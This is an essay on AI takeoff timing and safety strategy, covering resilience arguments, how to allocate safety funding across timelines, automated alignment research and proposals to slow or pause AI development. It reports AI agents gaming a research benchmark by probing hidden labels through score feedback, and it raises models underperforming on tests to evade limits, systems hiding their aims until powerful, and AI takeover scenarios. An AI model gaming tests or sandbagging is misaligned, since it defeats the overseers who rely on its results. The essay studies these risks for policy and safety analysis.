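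This is a serious omission, because workers and voters have often forced governments to change how they use technology, and they might also prevent gradual disempowerment. But resistance would be most effective early on. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, so it stops working once AI can replace them. Citizens also have less power over a government that can run its police and army without them.

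The argument does depend on AI becoming good enough to replace people in almost every role. Someone who thinks people will always have important work to do can reject the argument, whatever they think about takeoff speed.

### The case for resilience

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say they would rather prepare society for many kinds of harm than concentrate on superintelligence. They call this strategy resilience. It means reducing the damage when something goes wrong and making a shock, such as the release of a dangerous model, less likely to cause harm.

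Many of these defences are outside the AI model. If someone asks a model to write a persuasive email, the request often doesn't show whether the email is for an advertising campaign or a scam. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the scam whoever wrote it, and would also provide some protection against misaligned AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might turn out to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth, until further observations settled the question. They expect ordinary testing to remove AI systems that misunderstand instructions. For example, if a robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before giving it more important work. They treat deliberate deception as an engineering problem and say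 better AI can help detect it.

"AI as Normal Technology" opposes nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. It argues that if everyone relies on a few models, one flaw can affect them all, much as worms once spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. Limits would also concentrate power in a few companies. But the essay acknowledges that some measures that would make society more resilient, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control. Policymakers therefore can't always find a compromise that reduces both kinds of risk.

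In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that limits on access could delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only a few months, because openly available models are not far behind the best ones. They also point to automated tools that have long been far better than any unaided person at finding software flaws. Anyone could get these tools, and they became an important part of defence. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers had the advantage for a time in the early days of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and that the transition to AI won't be smooth by default. They also admit that governments have done too little to build resilience.

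#### How well does ordinary correction work?

The argument from testing works well for a robot that steals paper clips, but less well for a system that behaves properly until it has enough power, because such a system would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that developers can examine the inside of a system and use several layers of defence. These measures might be enough, but that is a prediction about unfinished research. Cautious customers also can't prevent mistakes inside the company that built the system.

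According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, the normal-technology view mostly depends on one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that there is no fast route to AI that is general and intelligent enough to behave differently from past technologies. The choice is to keep people in control even when it would be tempting not to. A slow takeoff would help confirm the prediction, but people would still have to choose to stay in control.

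Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies towards less human oversight, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to favour control because unreliable AI is bad for business. Both could be right at different times. A company has good reason to supervise a system that often makes mistakes, but less reason to pay for supervision once serious mistakes are rare. Rare mistakes could still be disastrous if the system is powerful enough.

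*AI Is Not Normal Technology* makes the more basic objection that slow effects don't prove AI resembles earlier technologies. It still accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, because the United States has to strengthen its defences as quickly as its adversaries improve their attacks.

A sudden explosion would also leave less time to build resilience. Hospitals and power companies need years to replace insecure systems, so they could do much more in a five-year takeoff than in a five-month one. People who expect slow progress therefore have a stronger case for relying on resilience, if governments use the time.

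### The case that remains

Most of the case for safety work holds even without a sudden explosion, as long as AI still becomes far more capable than people. AI systems could still have bad aims, hide them from testers and become impossible to replace. A small lead becoming decisive within months would be less of a worry, and more effort should go into the institutions that would oversee a long transition. *MIRI Conversations* draws a similar conclusion about slow takeoff and recommends focusing more on governance.

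The case for safety work is weaker if AI never becomes much more capable than people. An AI takeover would be much less likely, but criminals could still misuse AI, and companies or governments could use it to concentrate power. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such harms extremely serious, though unlikely to threaten human existence. They support early warning systems regardless of how AI develops.

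Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that preparing for superintelligent AI makes sense even if it is far off. If astronomers discovered that an asteroid would hit the Earth in 2069, people would not wait until 2068 to start work on a solution, because they could not know in advance how long finding one would take.

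The comparison is imperfect because astronomers can predict an asteroid's path decades ahead, while AI researchers don't know what kind of system they will have to make safe. Some early work will probably apply to the wrong kind of system. But Russell's point depends only on the danger being serious and the solution possibly taking a long time, and both can be true even if AI improves gradually.

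## How should beliefs about timing change what is done, and when?

Even if safety work should start early, people still have to choose which kind to do first. A student who finishes a doctorate in 2031 can't help with an intelligence explosion in 2027, and a test written for today's models may be useless by 2035.

### Why some work should wait

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord compares planning for distant threats to being nearsighted. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may find that another risk mattered more, that AI companies would have done the work anyway, or that a law would have helped more than a technical fix. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later.

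But some work benefits from an early start. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it early prevents more wasted effort. Skills and good organization help for longer if they are developed early. Recruitment can compound, because recruits bring in others, and Ord guessed that an hour of early recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has "serial depth", meaning that each stage has to finish before the next can begin. Extra people can't shorten such a sequence much, so it has to start early enough. Ord was least certain about serial depth as a reason to start early, because examples from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

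In the survey Ord used, the median expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. Because that was decades away, Ord recommended spending the next ten years mostly on strategy, training and growth, and leaving most research on specific risks until later.

That advice reverses when time is short. Suppose a researcher can either work alone or spend a year training two newcomers, who then need another year of practice to become as productive as the researcher. Training them produces 25 years of work instead of 10 if ten years remain, but only one year of work instead of two if two years remain. The two options produce the same amount of work if two and a half years remain. Nearsightedness also matters less when time is short, because researchers can study systems that resemble the ones they will have to make safe.

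### Preparing for an unlikely early date

Nobody knows how much time remains. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that this uncertainty favours work on early scenarios, even unlikely ones, because fewer people will have had time to work on them.

The argument depends on diminishing returns. If nobody knows whether a problem needs ten years of research or ten thousand, each doubling of the total effort adds roughly the same chance of solving it. The hundredth year of research is then worth ten times as much as the thousandth. Cotton-Barratt compares preparing for AI that arrives within 20 years (S, for soon) with preparing for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years away (L, for later):

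value of work on S ÷ value of work on L = (p_S ÷ p_L) × (n_S ÷ n_L) × (r_L ÷ r_S)

Here p is the probability of each scenario, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work that people will have done by the time they need a solution. (This r is not the returns to research effort.) Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios. By these estimates, work on the early scenario was about 3.3 times as valuable, even though that scenario was much less likely.

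This leaves out the possibility that work today attracts more work later. In a second model, a 1 percent increase in the work done so far keeps the total 1 percent higher permanently. Work on the later scenario is then about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth is somewhere between the two models.

The estimates varied too much to support a firm recommendation. Combining the lowest answers to each question gives a ratio of 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. The formula is more useful for showing what people need to estimate, and that a low probability alone is not enough reason to ignore an early date.

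Growth in the field is another reason to spend money early. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* recommends spending more now. It reports that funding linked to the effective altruism movement grew by roughly 37 percent a year from 2015 to 2021, a rate that multiplies funding more than sixfold in six years. If safety spending grows that fast, an extra dollar achieves much less at the end of the six years than at the beginning.

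### Dividing $100 million

All the numbers in the following example are invented. A funder has $100 million to divide between projects that produce results in one year and projects that take five. There is a 30 percent chance of an intelligence explosion within two years. Otherwise, it comes after the five-year projects have finished.

One-year projects help only if the explosion comes early, because they will be obsolete later, and five-year projects help only if it comes late. Other funders will spend $50 million on the early case and $150 million on the late one. In either case, each doubling of total spending does the same amount of good.

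The best plan is then to make everyone's combined spending match the odds. The total is $300 million, so 30 percent of it, or $90 million, should go to the early case. Others already provide $50 million of that, so the funder adds $40 million and puts the remaining $60 million into five-year projects. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | One-year projects | Five-year projects |
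|---|---|---|
| Original example | $40m | $60m |
| 10% chance of an early explosion | $0 | $100m |
| 20% chance | $10m | $90m |
| 40% chance | $70m | $30m |
| 50% chance | $100m | $0 |
| Others spend $20m on the early case and $180m on the late one | $70m | $30m |
| Others spend $100m on each | $0 | $100m |
| Work does half as much good in the early case | $3m | $97m |
| Work does twice as much good in the early case | $88m | $12m |
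| One-year projects keep a quarter of their value in the late case | $65m | $35m |
| Five-year projects achieve twice as much per dollar | $18m | $82m |

A change of ten percentage points in the odds moves $30 million, almost a third of the budget, because the funder is correcting the balance of everyone's spending. Other funders' spending matters just as much, so a funder who expects an early explosion should still put everything into slow projects if enough others are already preparing for the early case.

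How much people can still change also matters. If an explosion next year would leave no time to influence the AI companies, a high probability of one is not a good reason to spend money on that scenario. But if a few decisions in the next year would determine the outcome, even a small probability could justify spending most of the budget on it.

The example leaves out explosions between the second year and the fifth. Suppose the chance of one in that period is 20 percent, and one-year projects would still be useful then. The chance that an explosion comes before the slow projects finish rises to 50 percent, so the whole budget should go to one-year projects. The most important forecast for any project is therefore the chance that an explosion comes before that project produces useful results.

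### Planning for a range of dates

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gave a median date of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with an 80 percent range from 3 to 100 years away. A new book, for example, takes about five years to have much effect. Ord saw a one-in-five chance that transformative AI would arrive before then, so the book would keep 80 percent of its expected value. That is a small loss if the book is much better than the author's other options.

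That was before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Someone who now gives a 60 percent chance of transformative AI within five years should count only 40 percent of the book's value, so the book would have to be two and a half times as good as a project that pays off immediately. Ord also thinks that direct safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which further favours quick projects. Even so, he guessed that a person whose best option takes five to ten years would still find it the best about half the time after considering timelines.

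Longer timelines also change what work should be done. By 2035 there could be a different leading AI company, a Chinese chip industry that no longer needs imports, and voters angry about unemployment. A plan that depends on today's executives and officials could be worthless by then. Ord suggests keeping some projects that would work only in a different political climate, and spending less time on daily AI news.

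Ord thinks that governments and universities do too little to prepare for early arrival, but that safety professionals may already be focusing on it too much. Both can be true, because the best choice depends on who is making it. A health ministry that has done nothing about an early explosion should probably start there, while a safety charity surrounded by others preparing for an explosion in 2027 might do more good by training people for one in 2033.

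### Leaving the research to AI

Nearsightedness also gives people a reason to wait, because better tools might make the research much easier. If AI systems will soon do safety research quickly and cheaply, people could leave much of it to them. Whether that is wise depends on whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research, and whether people can trust the results.

The most encouraging evidence comes from two experiments that Anthropic published in 2026. The first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April), gave AI agents a problem similar to supervising an AI that is smarter than its supervisor. A small model labels examples, often wrongly, and a larger model has to learn from those labels without copying the mistakes. A training method's score is the share it closes of the gap between the small model's accuracy and the accuracy the larger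 model would reach with correct labels. For example, if those accuracies are 60 and 80 percent, a method that gets the larger model to 70 percent scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings on a forum. Their best method scored 0.97. The agents worked a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

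The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they could submit answers as often as they liked and see the score each time, so they could adapt their methods to the test. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but the other method that Wen and colleagues tested on these problems worked only on mathematics. When the team tried one of the agents' leading ideas on a much larger production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

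The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some found the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. On the coding problems, agents avoided the supervision problem by running the programs to see which worked. The team blocked some of these tricks, and the agents found others. Wen and colleagues conclude that the hard part of such research is shifting from having ideas to designing tests that agents can't game.

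In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner designed stricter tests. Their agents tried to reduce ten known faults in small models, including deception, flattery and obedience to malicious instructions. The agents never saw the test questions, a second AI system checked their code for cheating, and a hidden test measured whether the improvements carried over. The best methods reduced all ten faults relative to the untrained models and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

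Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The agents did better on all seven faults that those ideas covered, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

#### Could safety research fall behind?

Both experiments chose problems that a computer can score, but much of safety research can't be scored this way. Suppose a computer can score 90 percent of the work of making AI more capable but only 60 percent of the work of making it safe, and AI does the scorable part 20 times faster. Capability research then speeds up about sevenfold and safety research only 2.3-fold, so safety research falls behind even though it is faster than before. These percentages are invented, but the real gap is likely to be in the same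 direction, because a company can easily measure whether a model got better at predicting text and can't easily measure whether it is hiding its intentions.

People may also be unable to trust automated research. According to Chen and colleagues, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue that automated researchers are most dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because human judges may overlook their mistakes. Using more agents may not help, since in an experiment described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teams of AI agents found solutions that were more effective but less aligned than those of single agents.

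Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, writes that the only meaningful human role left in the April experiment was to propose research directions. Its agents progressed faster when people gave each one a different direction. In the August experiment, starting from an experienced researcher's idea made no difference. That suggests people are already losing this role on problems with good tests, but it is weak evidence about problems without them.

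In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment by themselves in ten years. He thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, might do it in a few years. A few months would probably not be enough even for them, because developers might have to stop and repeat training runs several times on the way to superintelligence.

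This changes which safety projects are urgent now. Trying many variations of a training method can wait, because agents may soon do it for $22 an hour. Designing tests and finding ways to check an agent's research are urgent, because people need both before they hand the work over to agents. If an explosion starts next year, they will have to use whatever tests exist by then.

### What to ask of companies and governments

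Each school's recommendations depend largely on how much warning it expects. Someone who expects little or none can't rely on a plan that starts when a warning sign appears. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) draws on research from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute to propose a treaty that would halt development in advance. An international body would monitor AI projects, ban large training runs and restrict research. Scher acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to tell dangerous AI from harmless AI.

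People who expect AI capabilities to rise quickly but visibly can plan to slow down or stop partway. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adjustment to take decades, so they recommend resilience, along with openness about what companies are doing.

Chan and colleagues don't assume any one of these futures, and their first priority is to find out what is happening. They want companies to report how they divide research spending among human researchers, AI researchers and experiments, which would allow much better estimates of the returns to research effort. They also suggest placing outside auditors in AI companies, as American nuclear regulators place inspectors at power plants.

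Their second priority is to develop ways to control the pace. One option is to limit how much capabilities can increase in a given period. For example, a limit of half Anthropic's recent pace would roughly return the company to its earlier pace. A company could evade such a limit by making its models underperform on tests, so enforcing the limit would also require inspectors. Chan and colleagues also suggest ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres and to isolate automated researchers from the internet. They warn that a government could abuse such powers to slow every company except a favoured one.

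The third priority is to prepare for the effects, with emergency plans, medical defences against AI-designed diseases, and legal limits on how governments use AI. Legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up, so governments would have to start before they knew whether an explosion was coming.

#### From an option to slow down to a call to do it

Leaders of AI companies moved towards slowing down during 2026. In June, according to Semafor, Anthropic said that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, also wanted mandatory tests and a legal power to block dangerous releases. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools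 to slow development if that ever became necessary, without calling for a pause now.

On 12 September Amodei went further and said the industry should slow down now. According to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), he warned that within six to 12 months AI could be able to lead a swarm that took over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for alignment. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic boss Amodei calls for AI slowdown* quotes him as saying "progress will still seem fast".

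The parts of Amodei's plan would take very different lengths of time. Anthropic could on its own give outside evaluators desks, badges and laptops, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised to do the same. Coordination among American companies might need exemptions from antitrust law. Agreement with China and other authoritarian states could take much longer, and without it American companies might lose their lead. If Amodei's warning is right, only the access for outside evaluators is likely to be ready in time.

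One reason to be wary of the proposal is that exemptions letting leading companies set standards together could help them keep out competitors. Axios had predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking to lock in its dominance. The risk to competition is a good reason for governments to write the rules, but it does not show that a slowdown is unnecessary.

#### A slowdown until 2040

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in the summer of 2026, recommends a much longer delay. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent an intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In the interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo lists the plan's four principles: buy time, make AI research public, spread AI widely, and make the progress reversible.

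The fourth principle requires countries to destroy the data centres built under the deal if it breaks down. Companies would keep building data centres during any long pause, so if the agreement collapsed after several years, they could otherwise race ahead with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. A government might refuse to destroy its data centres during a crisis, when they would be most valuable.

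The forum post *total research transparency would be nice* explains that the parties would publish their research to decide what to regulate, since each could then see the other's work and ask to ban parts of it. But publishing creates another difficulty, because a secret project could use the methods too. The plan's supporters reply that about 99 percent of the relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could monitor, so a secret project couldn't keep up.

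That reply is good while the open projects are advancing, but weaker once they pause, because a secret project then only has to pass a fixed level. If published methods kept becoming three times more efficient each year, after about four years 1 percent of the compute could do what all of it could do at the start. Progress should be slower than that under the plan, which would give inspectors more time to find such a project, though not unlimited time.

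The plan would pause AI development in the mid-2030s, when AI matches top experts but is not yet far beyond them. Pausing then gives researchers more capable systems to study and work with than an earlier pause would, but leaves a narrower safety margin. Kokotajlo's team gives the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if it does happen.

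| Proposal | Supporters | What it needs first | Main cost if no explosion was coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and outside auditors | Chan and colleagues; Amodei; Narayanan and Kapoor | Access to companies | Staff time and some risk of leaks |
| Ability to pause if necessary | Employees of leading AI companies | Ways to verify a pause | Small unless somebody misuses it |
| Slowing down now | Amodei | Coordination among companies and governments | A year or two of delayed benefits |
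| Slowdown until 2040 | AI Futures Project | A verified agreement with China | Intrusive inspection and lost privacy for research |
| Halt | Scher; Yudkowsky and Soares | An international treaty | Lost benefits for as long as it lasts |
| Resilience | Narayanan and Kapoor | Money and years of work | Small, because the defences are useful anyway |

### Steps that make sense on any timeline

Outside evaluators and standard reports are useful whether an intelligence explosion comes in 2027 or 2040. They may provide the only warning of an early explosion that people outside the companies get, and if it comes later, they build up years of data on whether AI research is speeding up. Better safety tests are also useful in either case, because both people and automated researchers need them.

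Equipment to verify an agreement is also worth funding early, because engineers have to design, test and install it before a pause can rely on it. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Kokotajlo's case, put the initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars. Governments can write emergency plans and build up medical defences without deciding which forecast to believe. Individuals can learn skills that would be useful in several futures.

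Planning around a single date is usually a mistake. In spring 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 28 percent chance that AI would match top experts at virtually everything during the current US presidential term, a 35 percent chance that it would do so during the next term, and a 37 percent chance that it would happen later. By his estimate, a plan that worked only if it happened during the next term would have a 65 percent chance of failing.

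In the funder example, spending the whole $100 million on the early case does about 80 percent as much expected good as the best split, and spending it all on the late case does about 87 percent as much. The average loss is modest, but the funder achieves nothing if the other case happens. The best split achieves more than half of what was possible in either case.

Other mistakes are harder to reverse. People who loudly predict an explosion in 2027 may lose the public's trust if it doesn't happen, even if they gave it only a 30 percent chance. Cotton-Barratt raised this problem in 2015, along with the opposite one, that researchers may avoid preparing for an unlikely early date because they would probably look foolish later. Stating probabilities clearly and avoiding a single headline year would help with both.

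Waiting until the date of an intelligence explosion is clear might leave only crude emergency measures. Forethought's essay compares waiting for certainty to a mayor hearing that a nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carrying on as if it won't.

Some rules have little effect unless AI progress is fast. For example, companies would rarely reach a limit on how fast capabilities can grow if progress turned out to be slow. A ban on large training runs, however, would delay useful AI whether or not an intelligence explosion was near, so supporting one requires much more confidence about the danger.
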